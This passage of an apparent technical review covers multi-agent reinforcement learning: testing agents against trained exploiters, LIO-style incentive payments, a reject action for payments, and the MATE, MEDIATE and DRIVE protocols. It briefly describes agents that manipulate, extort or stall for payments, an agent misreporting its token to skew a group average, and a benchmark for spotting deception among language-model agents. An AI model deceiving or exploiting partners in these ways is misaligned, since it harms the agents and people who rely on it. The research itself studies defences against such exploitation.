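Here $S(X, Y)$ is the average return of an agent that plays $X$ against a partner that plays $Y$, and $D$ is a defecting policy learned through selfish training. Safety is therefore the return an agent loses by playing $X$ instead of $D$ when its partner plays $D$.

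One test game was Coins, in which two agents move around a small grid and collect coins of two colours. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it collects, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. An agent that collected only coins of its own colour had a safety of −58.

Pairing an agent with a partner that defects from the start reveals whether the agent cooperates unconditionally. But this partner never gives the agent a reason to cooperate, so the test doesn't show how the agent responds when a partner first builds up cooperation and then exploits it.

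Testers can check for exploitation by pairing the agent with a partner that changes its behaviour during the run. The partner might reward the agent for work until the agent does it reliably, and then stop rewarding it. The tester adds up the agent's losses from when the rewards stop until the agent stops working.

The test result depends heavily on when the partner stops paying. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a recipient's probability of cooperating, $x$, falls at a rate proportional to $[x(1-x)]^2$ once payments end. It takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% from 99% as from 90%. If the partner stops paying too early, the agent will therefore stop cooperating sooner and look safer than it is.

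A partner that switches from defection to cooperation tests whether the agent can return to mutual cooperation. A partner that alternates between the two can reveal whether the agent forgives too readily. But these partners all follow scripts, so they only detect weaknesses the tester thought of.

### Exploiters trained against a frozen agent

A trained exploiter can find weaknesses that the tester did not anticipate. In the simplest version of this test, the tester freezes the agent's policy and trains a new agent to exploit it. Freezing the policy turns the game into an ordinary single-agent learning problem, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) explains. In that paper's tests of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a version with 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against more advanced versions.

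Ordinary opponents may miss an agent's weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) reports that self-play in the video game Boxing sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner. Ding notes that an average opponent might never find it, but a trained exploiter learned to reach the agent and beat it heavily.

If an exploiter fails, the agent may be safe, or the exploiter may have learned badly. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) therefore treats a trained exploiter's gain as a lower bound on the best possible exploiter's gain. It trains three exploiters with different algorithms and reports the highest result. Testers who do this should run the highest-scoring exploiter again on fresh episodes, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

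Ding also checked how accurately the exploiters measured exploitability. In two small games, Ding trained exploiters against known equilibrium strategies, whose exploitability should have been 0, and measured −0.03 and −0.08. The measurements for agents trained by self-play in the same games were 0.45 and 1.24, so the errors were small by comparison. In the video games, Ding trained exploiters from three random starting points against each trained agent, and later gave some of the exploiters five times as many episodes.

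Ding's games are zero-sum, so the exploiter's gain is the agent's loss. In a social dilemma, both agents can gain. For example, an exploiter that gives the future enough weight should learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat. The tester should therefore measure the agent's loss relative to the baseline, not the exploiter's gain. An exploiter that tries to minimize the agent's return gives a worst case, but few real opponents would accept losses of their own just to cause harm.

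Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a test of this kind in Coins. A selfish learner learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with their own strategy, amTFT, which temporarily withdraws cooperation when its partner gains too much by defecting. They also tried the test in a version of the video game Pong but found the learning algorithm unstable.

A frozen agent also does not learn from incentive rewards, so an exploiter cannot use them to teach a frozen LIO agent to work and then withdraw them.

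Some agents can still adapt when their parameters are frozen. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained an agent that adjusts to its partner within an episode, based on what has happened so far, then froze its parameters and trained a new agent only against it. The new agent learned to shape the frozen agent's behaviour and extort it, getting more cooperation than it gave in return.

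### Exploiters that face a learning agent

A test for steering or withdrawn payments has to run the exploiter against an agent that is still learning. The exploiter should also be trained to maximize its total reward over the agent's whole learning process, because it may accept early losses to gain more later.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses such exploiters while developing DUOS, a learned rule for updating an agent's policy. In each of six rounds, the rule is held fixed while an exploiter trains against an agent that uses it. The exploiter can see the agent's current policy and chooses its own policy after each of the agent's updates. The test is demanding because few real opponents would know this much.

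The method then trains the rule further against a mixture of partners that includes the exploiters. It chooses the mixture of exploiters by how much they harm DUOS, which in the prisoner's dilemma is not the same as how much they gain. Because DUOS trains against these exploiters, a final test needs new ones.

This kind of test takes a lot of computation because each attempt by the exploiter requires a complete training run of the agent. LIO agents took 20,000 episodes to converge in Nikkhoo and colleagues' two-agent Escape Room. If an exploiter needed 10,000 attempts against a learner like that, the test would take 200 million episodes.

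Using an LIO agent as the exploiter, as in Yang and colleagues' one-sided Escape Room, takes less compute. However, LIO only looks one update ahead, so it could miss a plan that increases its reward only after many updates.

### Why a safe agent must also cooperate

An agent can do well in all these tests by never cooperating. An agent that always defects has a safety of 0 by definition, and in the prisoner's dilemma no exploiter can push it below its guaranteed value, but it gives up the gains from cooperation. A test should therefore measure at least the agent's loss to exploiters and its gain with partners willing to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise aims for agents that achieve high collective welfare but stop cooperating when they have evidence that a partner is uncooperative.

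Lerer and Peysakhovich measured the gain from cooperation by pairing each strategy with a copy of itself. They used Coins and a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, so the best joint outcome is for neither side to score. They ran 1,000 games for each pair of strategies.

| Strategy | Coins: safety | Coins: return with a copy | Pong: safety | Pong: return with a copy |
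|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −58 | 68 | −18 | −1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| amTFT | −16 | 63 | −1 | −2 |

Grim trigger cooperates until its partner deviates from the cooperative policy, then defects for the rest of the game. It scored the same as always defecting because it treats even harmless deviations as defection. amTFT instead estimates how much the partner gained from its action, so it could keep cooperating with a copy of itself.

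Another test is to measure how much more a partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting, which indicates whether a learning partner is likely to learn to cooperate. In Coins, the measured difference was 33 against amTFT, −41 against an unconditional cooperator and −58 against a defector.

These figures give a rough idea of when amTFT's losses to defectors are worth accepting. Suppose two amTFT agents earn about as much as a pure cooperator earns against amTFT. An amTFT agent then earns about 33 more than an agent that always defects when its partner uses amTFT, and 16 less when its partner is a defector. If all partners are of these two types, amTFT is the better choice once about a third of them use it.

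An agent that scores well with a copy of itself may not treat other cooperators well. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a "status-quo loss". Each agent also learned from imagined episodes in which both agents repeat their last actions for up to ten steps. This is meant to make the long-term cost of mutual defection outweigh the short-term gain from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of these agents cooperated almost perfectly.

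Badjatiya and colleagues then trained the agent in a smaller version of Coins with partners whose policies never changed. It learned to always defect, whether its partner always defected or always cooperated. They describe the agent as resistant to exploitation and able to exploit. But defecting is the best response to either partner, so an ordinary selfish learner should reach the same result.

Their experiment also shows that an agent's return with an unconditional cooperator is a poor measure of cooperation, because the agent can raise its own return by exploiting the partner. A better test pairs the agent with partners that stop cooperating when it defects, and reports their returns as well as the agent's.

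### Test suites

Several collections of games support parts of this procedure. SocialJax, by Guo and colleagues, has nine environments, including Coins, Cleanup and three versions of Harvest. Its tests of selfish agents among cooperative ones are similar to the always-defect test, but the defectors are learned instead of scripted. It has no payment channel like LIO's. The nearest equivalent is Gift Refinement, a game in which an agent can give away tokens that then become more valuable, and gains only if others give in return. In this game, agents trained on their own rewards earned 105, while agents trained on a common reward earned 505.

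SocialJax also measures cooperation directly, for example by counting cleaned river tiles in Cleanup or apples left on the map in Harvest. However, Guo and colleagues point out that Harvest agents that never pick apples get a high cooperation score even though they earn nothing.

SocialJax's speed could make exploiter tests more practical. Guo and colleagues ran a billion steps of Coins in under three hours, while the faster of two setups using the older suite Melting Pot took about 150 hours. The 200 million Escape Room episodes estimated above would total at most a billion steps, but more complex games run more slowly and have longer episodes. SocialJax's algorithms train groups of agents together, so a tester would have to add the exploiters.

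Melting Pot has a standard procedure for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, but SocialJax notes that Melting Pot requires a lot of computation. Such tests can show whether cooperation depends on having trained with the same partners, but partners chosen in advance do not search for an agent's weaknesses.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) contains twenty games whose equilibria can be calculated exactly or numerically. Its reference solvers make it easier to set a baseline without relying on a particular training run. The paper suggests that developers use its audit before deployment to check how agents cope with failing partners or adversarial manipulation.

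*M3-BENCH* (2026) tests language-model agents in games arranged in four levels, from individual preferences to group dilemmas and games with hidden information. It evaluates what agents do, the reasons they give and what they tell one another. This could help a tester spot deception that has not yet affected the agents' returns, but the tester would still need a baseline for each agent to measure exploitation.

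## Letting an agent refuse payments

LIO's recipients cannot refuse payments, so they learn from every payment they receive. The simplest defence is to ignore all payments and learn from environment reward alone, as Nikkhoo and colleagues' manipulator did. Other agents cannot exploit such an agent through payments, but it also earns nothing by working for them. A useful rule would refuse the payments that lead to losses and accept the rest. In his thesis, Chelărescu tried a simple version of this rule by giving each LIO agent an action that discards what the other agent sends.

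### The reject action

If $\mathcal{A}$ is an agent's original set of actions, Chelărescu extends it to

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{reject}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \{\text{reject-reward}\}$$

When an agent takes the new action, any payment sent to it is left out of its reward and so doesn't affect its next update. The giver still loses the full amount. Chelărescu modelled the action on the give-reward actions that Yang and colleagues compared with LIO. He hoped that givers would learn to pay at least the recipient's opportunity cost, because recipients would explore refusing and might do better that way.

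The thesis describes the action in two ways, which differ in what an agent gives up by rejecting a payment. In the formula, rejecting replaces the ordinary action, so an agent that rejects does nothing else in that step. In the conclusion, the agent rejects and takes an ordinary action in the same step.

If rejecting takes up the whole step and the agent stays where it is, it cannot both move to the lever and refuse the payment for moving there. Rejecting then has the same effect on the game as staying put, except that the agent also loses any payment for staying put. LIO's payments are never negative, so within the step rejecting can never earn more than staying put, which the agent could already do. Rejecting also uses up time in longer games such as Yang and colleagues' Cleanup, where an agent would give up one of its 50 steps each time it refused. In the prisoner's dilemma, this version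 would need an extra rule because each agent has to cooperate or defect in every round.

If the agent can reject a payment in the same step as it moves, it loses only the payment and no time. However, it must then learn about six combinations of moves and accept-or-reject choices instead of three moves, and payments have less effect early in training. An untrained agent acts roughly at random, so it refuses about half of what it is offered. In Escape Room, LIO can pay at most 2, so the agent receives at most 1 on average, which equals the penalty for pulling the lever. Until the agent learns to accept payments, even the largest one gives it no reason to pull the lever.

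In both versions, the agent probably has to decide whether to refuse a payment before it knows the amount. In Yang and colleagues' Escape Room, all agents commit to their actions and reveal them before the incentive functions set the payments. If Chelărescu kept this order, a recipient could learn to refuse every payment it gets at the lever, but it could not refuse a payment of 0.5 and accept one of 1.5.

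### What happened in Escape Room

Chelărescu tested the action in two-agent Escape Room with the door worth 1.1, using LIO's default settings and training the agents for about 100,000 time steps. In this game, independent agents get 0, while one of two ordinary LIO agents ends up pulling the lever unpaid. When the agents could reject payments, neither ended up exploited, but neither pulled the lever, and both got 0.

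Together, the agents lost little by this. Their exploitative arrangement had earned them a combined 0.1 per episode, which was the 1.1 for leaving minus the penalty of 1. Without it, the lever-puller was better off by 1 and its partner was worse off by 1.1.

Chelărescu concludes that rejecting payments usually makes cooperation fail, but the evidence for this is thin. The thesis does not give the number of runs, whereas Yang and colleagues report 20 for their Escape Room experiments. It also does not report how often the agents refused payments, so cooperation could have failed without much refusal. Returns and exploitation may also have varied more during training with the reject action. The axis for returns spans −6 to 4 with it and −2 to 1 without it, and the axis for exploitation reaches 4 instead of 2. If the curves fill these axes, at least one agent was temporarily worse off than it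 would have been under ordinary LIO. A giver that keeps offering payments and is charged even when they are refused could lose that much.

No later study appears to have tested this reject action again, in Escape Room or elsewhere.

### The range of acceptable payments

A payment leaves neither agent worse off if it is at least the recipient's opportunity cost and at most what the giver gains from the work.

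In Escape Room, the recipient's opportunity cost is 1, the penalty for pulling the lever, and the giver can pay at most the reward for the door. Acceptable payments therefore range from 1 to 1.1 in Chelărescu's version and from 1 to 10 in the original.

Suppose that one agent in the prisoner's dilemma defects and pays the other to cooperate. Before the payment, the giver gets 0 and the recipient gets −3. If both defected, each would get −2, so a payment from 1 to 2 leaves neither agent worse off than under mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, and no payment can match that for both, because the recipient would need at least 2 and the giver could pay at most 1.

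| Game | Acceptable payments | Most that LIO can pay | Acceptable share of LIO's payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, door worth 1.1 | 1 to 1.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Escape Room, door worth 10 | 1 to 10 | 2 | 50% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, giver defects | 1 to 2 | 3 | 33% |

The width of the range is the agents' total gain from the arrangement, which is 0.1, 9 and 1 in these three cases. The width doesn't determine how they divide that gain. For contracts that agents accept or veto before play, *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves that the agent making the only offer takes the whole gain. A recipient that can refuse may therefore still receive barely 1.

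When two agents pay each other to cooperate, as a pair of LIO agents does in the prisoner's dilemma, the payments largely cancel out. Each agent gets −1 from the game, plus what it receives and minus what it sends. However large the payments are, both agents do at least as well as under mutual defection if the payments differ by no more than 1.

The giver can also end up outside the range. In Cleanup, the apple collector overpaid and finished far below its independent baseline. Chelărescu notes that his reject action would not help the collector, because the collector is the one sending the payments. The collector would need a limit on its own spending, based on how much the cleaning is worth to it.

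### Does the narrow range explain the collapse?

With the door worth 1.1, a giver that pays the recipient exactly its opportunity cost keeps 0.1 per successful episode. If the giver goes to the door and the recipient doesn't go to the lever, the giver loses 1. LIO's default settings make at least 10% of actions random in this game, so even a recipient that has fully learned to pull the lever misses it about 7% of the time. This alone cuts the giver's average gain to about 0.03 per episode.

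Refusals narrow the margin further if the recipient can reject a payment while it moves. Half of its random choices are refusals, so it turns down at least 5% of payments. For the recipient to break even on average, the giver has to send about 1.05, and it loses this amount even when the recipient refuses. The acceptable range is therefore only 1.05 to 1.1. If the recipient refused more than about 9% of payments at random, no payment would leave both agents as well off as staying put. If the door were worth 10, this limit would be 90%, or 50% if the giver could send no more than 2.

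The narrow range could therefore explain the collapse by itself, and the experiment is weak evidence about games in which cooperation is worth more. But other features of the design could also cause the collapse. If rejecting takes up a whole step, two of an agent's four actions keep it at the start, so an untrained agent goes to the lever a quarter of the time instead of a third. Its partner then earns an average of about −0.5 instead of −0.3 by going to a door worth 1.1, which pushes both agents more strongly towards staying put. The giver also has fewer lever pulls to reward.

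A rerun with the door worth 2, 5 and 10 would show how much the range matters. It should measure exploitation against the guaranteed value of 0, because independent learners do too badly with the door worth 10 to serve as a baseline. It should also include agents with an extra action that does nothing, to separate the effect of refusal from the effect of having another way to stay in place.

Another good test would be Yang and colleagues' one-sided Escape Room, where the giver underpaid the lever-puller although it could easily have given more. If the ability to refuse raised the lever-puller's payment above 1, refusal would have improved the terms of cooperation rather than ending it.

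### Why ordinary learning favours acceptance

The reject action has a more basic problem that would remain even if the range were wide. The explanation below is based on an analysis of the learning rule rather than on experimental results.

Suppose that a recipient pulls the lever, gets an offer of $g$, and refuses with probability $\rho$. Its expected reward is

$$(1-\rho)\,g - 1$$

Raising $\rho$ changes this at a rate of $-g$, so while the giver is paying, the policy gradient pushes the recipient to refuse less. Once the payments stop, $g$ is zero and the gradient on $\rho$ disappears. Refusing therefore never increases the reward from the current episode.

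Refusing payments would have helped the recipient earlier, before it learned to pull the lever reliably. But the loss it would avoid comes many episodes later, and its return counts only rewards within the current episode. Agents learn poorly from a give-reward action for the same reason. Chelărescu suggests that refusing early payments might lead the recipient to a better policy later in the same episode. Escape Room offers little opportunity for this, since an episode lasts at most five steps.

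On this analysis, LIO agents with a reject action should learn to accept almost everything and be as easy to exploit as before. In Chelărescu's experiment, they stayed at the start instead. The reject action is therefore more likely to have disrupted cooperation early in training than the agents are to have learned when to refuse, but we would need records of how often they refused to tell.

Agents would learn to reject every fine and keep every gift, because the gradient favours refusal when $g$ is negative. In his earlier review, Chelărescu warns that a central planner raises serious ethical issues if agents cannot refuse its rewards and punishments. But if agents could refuse individual punishments, the planner could no longer deter anything.

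### Learners that do refuse low offers

Reinforcement learning can produce useful refusal under other conditions. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied Q-learners in a repeated ultimatum game. In each round, one agent proposes how to divide a sum of 1. The other has an acceptance threshold, and neither agent gets anything if the offer is below it. If there were only one round, a purely selfish responder should accept any positive offer.

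The proposer could offer a low share, half, or a high share, and the responder chose its threshold from the same three values. The agents took turns in the two roles, and each based its choice on the offer and threshold from the previous round. Zheng and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs for each setting.

When the learners retained past experience and gave enough weight to future rewards, nearly all of them offered half and refused lower offers. Learners that quickly overwrote old experience, or that gave weight mainly to the current round, usually made and accepted low offers. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the share of agents that insisted on half fell as the low offer rose, from almost all at 0.1 to about 80% at 0.25 and about 50% at 0.45.

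Refusing a low offer can lead the proposer to raise it. Suppose a responder that has been accepting low offers tries rejecting anything below half, so the round ends without a deal. In some runs the proposer then raises its offer, and the pair settles on equal shares. In other runs the proposer keeps its offer low, and the responder goes back to accepting it.

A LIO recipient with a reject action lacks most of what lets a responder in the ultimatum game learn to refuse an offer in order to get better ones later. The ultimatum game treats all the rounds as one long interaction, so the responder's estimate of future reward includes the better offers that a refusal may bring. A LIO recipient's return covers only the current episode, so it excludes any better offers in later episodes. The responder's threshold also depends on the amount offered, whereas the LIO recipient probably doesn't know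 the amount when it refuses.

The two refusals also differ in how much they harm the other side. In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose offer is refused loses its own share. In Escape Room, an agent that refuses a payment while pulling the lever does its partner no immediate harm. The partner can still leave by the door, and it pays whether or not the payment is accepted, so the refusal hurts it only if the recipient later stops pulling the lever.

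These differences suggest that a designer could improve the reject action by putting the whole relationship into one long episode, showing the recipient the offer before it acts, and letting it refuse the payment and the work together. The agent would also need a threshold for accepting offers. In a game such as Cleanup, it may not know its opportunity cost in advance, but it could learn a threshold. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study in which Q-learners on a grid learned whether to raise, lower or keep their thresholds in steps. They reached fairer outcomes than agents that imitated others.

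### Looking ahead before accepting

Chelărescu's own proposal for future work is to give the recipient the kind of foresight that LIO gives the giver. The recipient would have a rejection function, trained separately from its policy, that takes into account how accepting a payment would change the policy. He describes the idea in words. One way to write it is to let the rejection function, with parameters $\phi$, give each payment $g_t$ a weight $w_\phi$ between 0 and 1. The recipient's policy parameters would then change from $\theta$ to

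$$\hat\theta(\phi) = \theta + \delta\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(r^{\text{env}}_t + w_\phi\, g_t\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The recipient would play another episode with the new policy and adjust $\phi$ to increase its return in that episode.

When deciding whether to refuse payments, the recipient has to count them in its return along with its environment reward. LIO's giver judges the effect of its payments by its environment reward alone. If the recipient did the same, it would refuse every payment for pulling the lever, because pulling it always lowers its environment reward by 1 and the reward for leaving goes to another agent.

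But an agent that looks only one update ahead will accept payments that later lead to a loss. Suppose a giver pays 1.5 for each of 100 episodes and then stops, but the recipient keeps pulling the lever for 200 more. The recipient gains 0.5 in each paid episode and loses 1 in each unpaid one, so it ends 150 behind. At the start, accepting looks profitable unless the recipient looks more than 150 episodes ahead, and even in the 99th episode, the next one is still profitable.

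Yang and colleagues suggest that a giver could account for longer-term effects by following a series of the recipient's updates while its own incentive function stays fixed. A recipient that used the same method and assumed the giver's incentive function was fixed would miss the danger, because the loss comes when the giver changes its payments. The recipient would need to model the giver's learning as well as its own to predict how the giver will respond once the work has become routine. Chelărescu points to research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and want, as relevant.

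### Caps, discounts and refunds

Simpler rules can block particular kinds of harmful payment without requiring the agent to look ahead. One such rule is a cap on how much of a payment counts towards the recipient's reward. LIO already limits payments, but it does so in the sender's network, where a manipulator can bypass the limit. Nikkhoo and colleagues' manipulator did this by sending 50 per step. The recipient therefore has to apply the cap itself, and the cap must be above its opportunity cost, or the recipient will refuse honest work too.

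A cap on each step's payment would stop only part of that attack. Suppose a manipulator sends a constant payment and the recipient counts at most 2 per step. Staying at the start for all five steps is then worth about 9.8, while leaving at once through an open door worth 10 gives 12 in total, so an agent that can leave does better to leave. But an agent that pulls the lever, allowing its partner to leave immediately, gets only 1, so it would still do better to stall. If the cap of 2 applied to the whole episode, stalling would be worth 2 and pulling the lever 1, which leaves only the usual opportunity cost.

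Caps only limit large payments, so they don't protect a recipient when the giver stops paying. The recipient gets some protection if it counts only a fraction $w$ of each payment when it learns, because the giver must then send more than $1/w$ to get the lever pulled. With $w = 0.8$, the minimum is 1.25, so the recipient gains at least 0.25 per episode beyond its opportunity cost. After 1,000 paid episodes, it could pull the lever unpaid for 250 episodes before it was worse off than if it had stayed put.

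The discount also rules out arrangements in which the work is worth less than 1.25 to the giver. With the door worth 1.1, the agents could cooperate only if $w$ was at least 0.91. With the door worth 10, a discount of 0.8 would still allow most of the range, and a sufficient payment would fit within LIO's limit of 2.

Refunding refused payments would fix a different flaw in Chelărescu's design. If the giver pays only for what the recipient accepts, random refusals no longer use up its gain, and it can raise its offer to make up for them without spending more on average. If LIO's givers could see a refusal before setting the payment, they might learn to send nothing, which would have a similar effect without a refund. However, a refund gives the giver free work whenever the recipient refuses payment but still pulls the lever, so it works best if refusing the payment also cancels the work.

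An agent could also learn a separate discount for each partner based on that partner's past conduct, which is a form of reputation. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a related idea on an agent that learns from the approval of several evaluators, 80% of whom are biased. In a simulated hopping task, the biased evaluators penalized speed, and a standard agent learned to stand still. An agent that learned how far to trust each evaluator reduced the weight of the biased ones towards zero and recovered its best performance. A giver that pays well at first and then stops differs from these evaluators because it earns a high weight when the recipient most needs to be careful.

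Learning whom to ignore can also make agents too suspicious. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), agents had to reach agreement by exchanging messages, though some agents were unreliable. Each agent learned which neighbours to trust, and the group agreed much more often as a result. But agents trusted few of their neighbours, and their trust was often not returned. If agents filtered payments in the same way, a willing giver and a willing worker could fail to cooperate because only one of them trusted the other.

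## Fixing payments by protocol or contract

An agent that can only accept or refuse payments must work out which ones will eventually harm it. Protocols and contracts restrict the giver instead. Under a protocol, all agents follow the same rules for when to pay, how much to pay and how to respond. Under a contract, they agree on payments before the game starts and cannot change them later.

### Requests and replies in MATE

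In mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE), agents pay each other in tokens of a fixed size $x$, and the recipient of a token can answer it. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, introduced the protocol. It runs after every step of the game:

1. Each agent checks whether the step went at least as well as it expected. One version of MATE computes $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the agent's own estimate of its future return. If the result is zero or more, the agent sends a token of $+x$ to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with. This is the request.
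2. A neighbour that receives a request adds the token to its own reward and repeats the check. It replies with $+x$ if the result is zero or more, and with $-x$ otherwise.
3. Each agent learns from its environment reward plus the tokens it received in requests and replies.

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with $x = 1$. If both cooperate, each receives a request and a positive reply, which raises its reward from −1 to 1. If only one cooperates, the defector sends a request, which raises the cooperator's reward from −3 to −2. The cooperator is still worse off than it expected, so it replies with −1, which lowers the defector's reward from 0 to −1. Mutual defection still gives each agent −2.

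The token has to be large enough to outweigh both greed and fear. With $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$ as defined earlier, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give the condition

$$x \ge \max\Bigl\{P - S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\Bigr\}$$

In this game the minimum token value is 1. The token also has an upper limit, because a large one can satisfy an exploited agent. An agent used to getting −1 per round would accept a token of 3 from a defector, since −3 + 3 = 0 is more than it expected. It would then reply with +3, rewarding the defection.

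Phan and colleagues report significantly more cooperation with MATE than with earlier payment methods in three social dilemmas. A longer article, *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), also tests MATE when agents deviate from the protocol and when communication fails.

A defector that sends no requests avoids the negative reply and keeps its payoff of 0, while the cooperator gets −3. This advantage should not last, because the cooperator now learns from its unmodified reward and has reason to defect too. A defector does more damage if it keeps sending requests but ignores the negative replies when it learns. With a token of 1.5, the cooperator's modified reward is −1.5, which is better than the −2 for defecting, so it learns to keep cooperating.

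That cooperator still gets −3 from the environment. A sender loses nothing by giving a token, and two cooperators create four tokens per round, so tokens are training signals rather than transfers of anything the agents own. A test for exploitation should therefore compare only environment rewards.

### Agreeing on the token in MEDIATE

A fixed token size suits only some games. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven token sizes from 0 to 8 in Coins and measured the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour. A token of 1 worked well with two, four and six agents, but failed when the game's rewards were scaled down. With more agents, 1.5 worked best and the range of good values narrowed.

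Altmann and colleagues then let two agents use tokens of different sizes. Cooperation was highest when both used 1 or both used 2, and it fell as the difference between their tokens grew. They attribute this to the agent with the larger token having more influence over its partner than the partner has over it.

MEDIATE therefore has agents calculate tokens from their own experience and then agree on a common value. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1. After each epoch (a batch of ten episodes), it changes the token by

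$$0.1 \times \frac{\text{change in its average value estimate}}{\text{previous average value estimate}} \times |r_{\min}|$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest environment reward it has seen. The last factor keeps the token in proportion to the game's rewards. Tokens cannot fall below zero.

The agents use additive secret sharing to agree on a token value without revealing their own. An agent with a token of 1.2 might split it into 0.7, −0.4 and 0.9, keep one share and send the others to two neighbours. Each agent then adds up the shares it holds and sends out the sum. These sums add up to the total of all tokens, so dividing by the number of agents gives the average. Agents in the synchronized variant start the next update from this average, while those in the isolated variant use it for payments but keep updating their own tokens separately.

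Altmann and colleagues trained each method for 5,000 epochs and averaged the results over eight runs. AutoMATE is MEDIATE without the agreement step.

| Method | Scaled-down Coins, 2 agents: own-colour share | Coins, 6 agents: own-colour share | Harvest: group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, synchronized | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1212 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1232 |
| AutoMATE | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1204 |
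| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1192 |
| Independent learners | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1220 |

Independent learners did no better than agents that ignored colour, which would score 0.50 with two agents and about 0.17 with six. With six agents, most of MEDIATE's advantage came from the agreement step. The results in Harvest provide little evidence about cooperation, because independent learners did about as well as the better variant of MEDIATE, given margins of error of around 20.

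All these agents followed the protocol, and Altmann and colleagues say that MEDIATE still needs tests with adversaries. The agreement step is an obvious target because an agent could report a false token. If three agents have tokens of 1.5 and a fourth reports 9.5, the average becomes 3.5, and secret sharing hides which agent reported the outlier. In the synchronized variant, the damage can also accumulate because every agent starts its next update from the distorted average.

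### Payments that follow the rewards in DRIVE

Altmann, Phan and colleagues designed DRIVE for games whose rewards change during training, for example because a sensor wears out or demand rises. Agents report rewards to one another, and the differences between these rewards become the payments, so there is no token value to set.

When a step goes at least as well as agent $i$ expected, the agent sends its reward $r_i$ to its neighbours as a request. Each neighbour $j$ replies with

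$$\Delta_{i,j} = \bar r_j - r_i$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the neighbour's own average reward in the current epoch. The reply is negative if the neighbour has been earning less than the sender. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$r_i^{\text{DRIVE}} = r_i - \min_j \Delta_{j,i} + \min_j \Delta_{i,j}$$

The middle term comes from requests the agent receives, and raises its reward if a neighbour earned more than the agent's average. The last term is the lowest reply to the agent's own request, so the neighbour that is worst off determines the penalty. The middle term is zero if the agent receives no requests, and the last term is zero if it receives no replies.

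Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports 0, the cooperator's average is −3, and the reply is −3. This swaps their payoffs, with the defector's modified reward falling to −3 and the cooperator's rising to 0. Altmann and colleagues prove that in every prisoner's dilemma, these payments make cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does. Because the payments are differences between rewards, the result still holds if all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount.

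The full swap happens only once the cooperator's average has fallen to −3. If two agents have been cooperating and one defects once, the other's average is still about −1, so the reply is −1 and the defector gets −1, the same as if it had cooperated. The penalty grows only as exploitation continues. Altmann and colleagues chose to use averages partly so that one lucky or unlucky step would not trigger a large payment.

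The experiments compared DRIVE with independent learners, LIO, MATE with a token of 1, and inequity aversion, which reduces an agent's reward when others earn more or less than it does. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 epochs in the prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. With unchanged rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in both versions of Coins and in Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead in four-agent Coins and MATE in Harvest.

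The differences were much larger when rewards changed. Altmann and colleagues tested a steady increase to five times the original rewards, a decay to about 2% of them, a scale that started at ten times the original and rose in steps, and a fading oscillation. DRIVE's results barely changed under the first three. Under the oscillation, its agents cooperated less when rewards neared zero, but their cooperation then recovered. MATE held up only in Harvest under the steady increase, and in some other cases it did worse than independent learners. LIO held up in four-agent Coins but cooperated much less elsewhere.

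For the scale that started at ten, incentives that were too small explain the failures in the prisoner's dilemma. Fear alone requires a MATE token of at least 10 at that scale, and these agents used 1. LIO could give an incentive of at most 3, while cooperating meant giving up a reward of 10.

DRIVE also treats any difference in reward as a sign of exploitation, a limitation that doesn't show up in these games. In Escape Room, if the agent at the door reports its reward of 10, the lever-puller replies with −11, which reduces the door agent's reward to −1. That agent would have received 0 by staying at the start, so DRIVE would probably discourage the best outcome in games that need unequal roles.

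### What happens when agents break the DRIVE protocol

Altmann and colleagues analyse rule-breaking mathematically, but every agent in their experiments followed the protocol. With two agents, a defector that sends no request keeps its payoff of 0 and leaves the cooperator with −3. They argue that a silent defector loses the benefits of mutual adjustment, but this loss is negligible in the prisoner's dilemma, since the replies between two steady cooperators are zero. The cooperator is better protected by the fact that it now learns from its unmodified reward, which gives it reason to defect as well.

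A defector that sends requests but ignores the penalties is more dangerous. The cooperator's modified reward is then 0, compared with −2 for defecting, so it learns to keep cooperating even though it gets −3 from the environment. DRIVE only changes the rewards each agent learns from, but between two agents its adjustments always add up to zero, so a system could collect them as real payments, which would compensate the cooperator.

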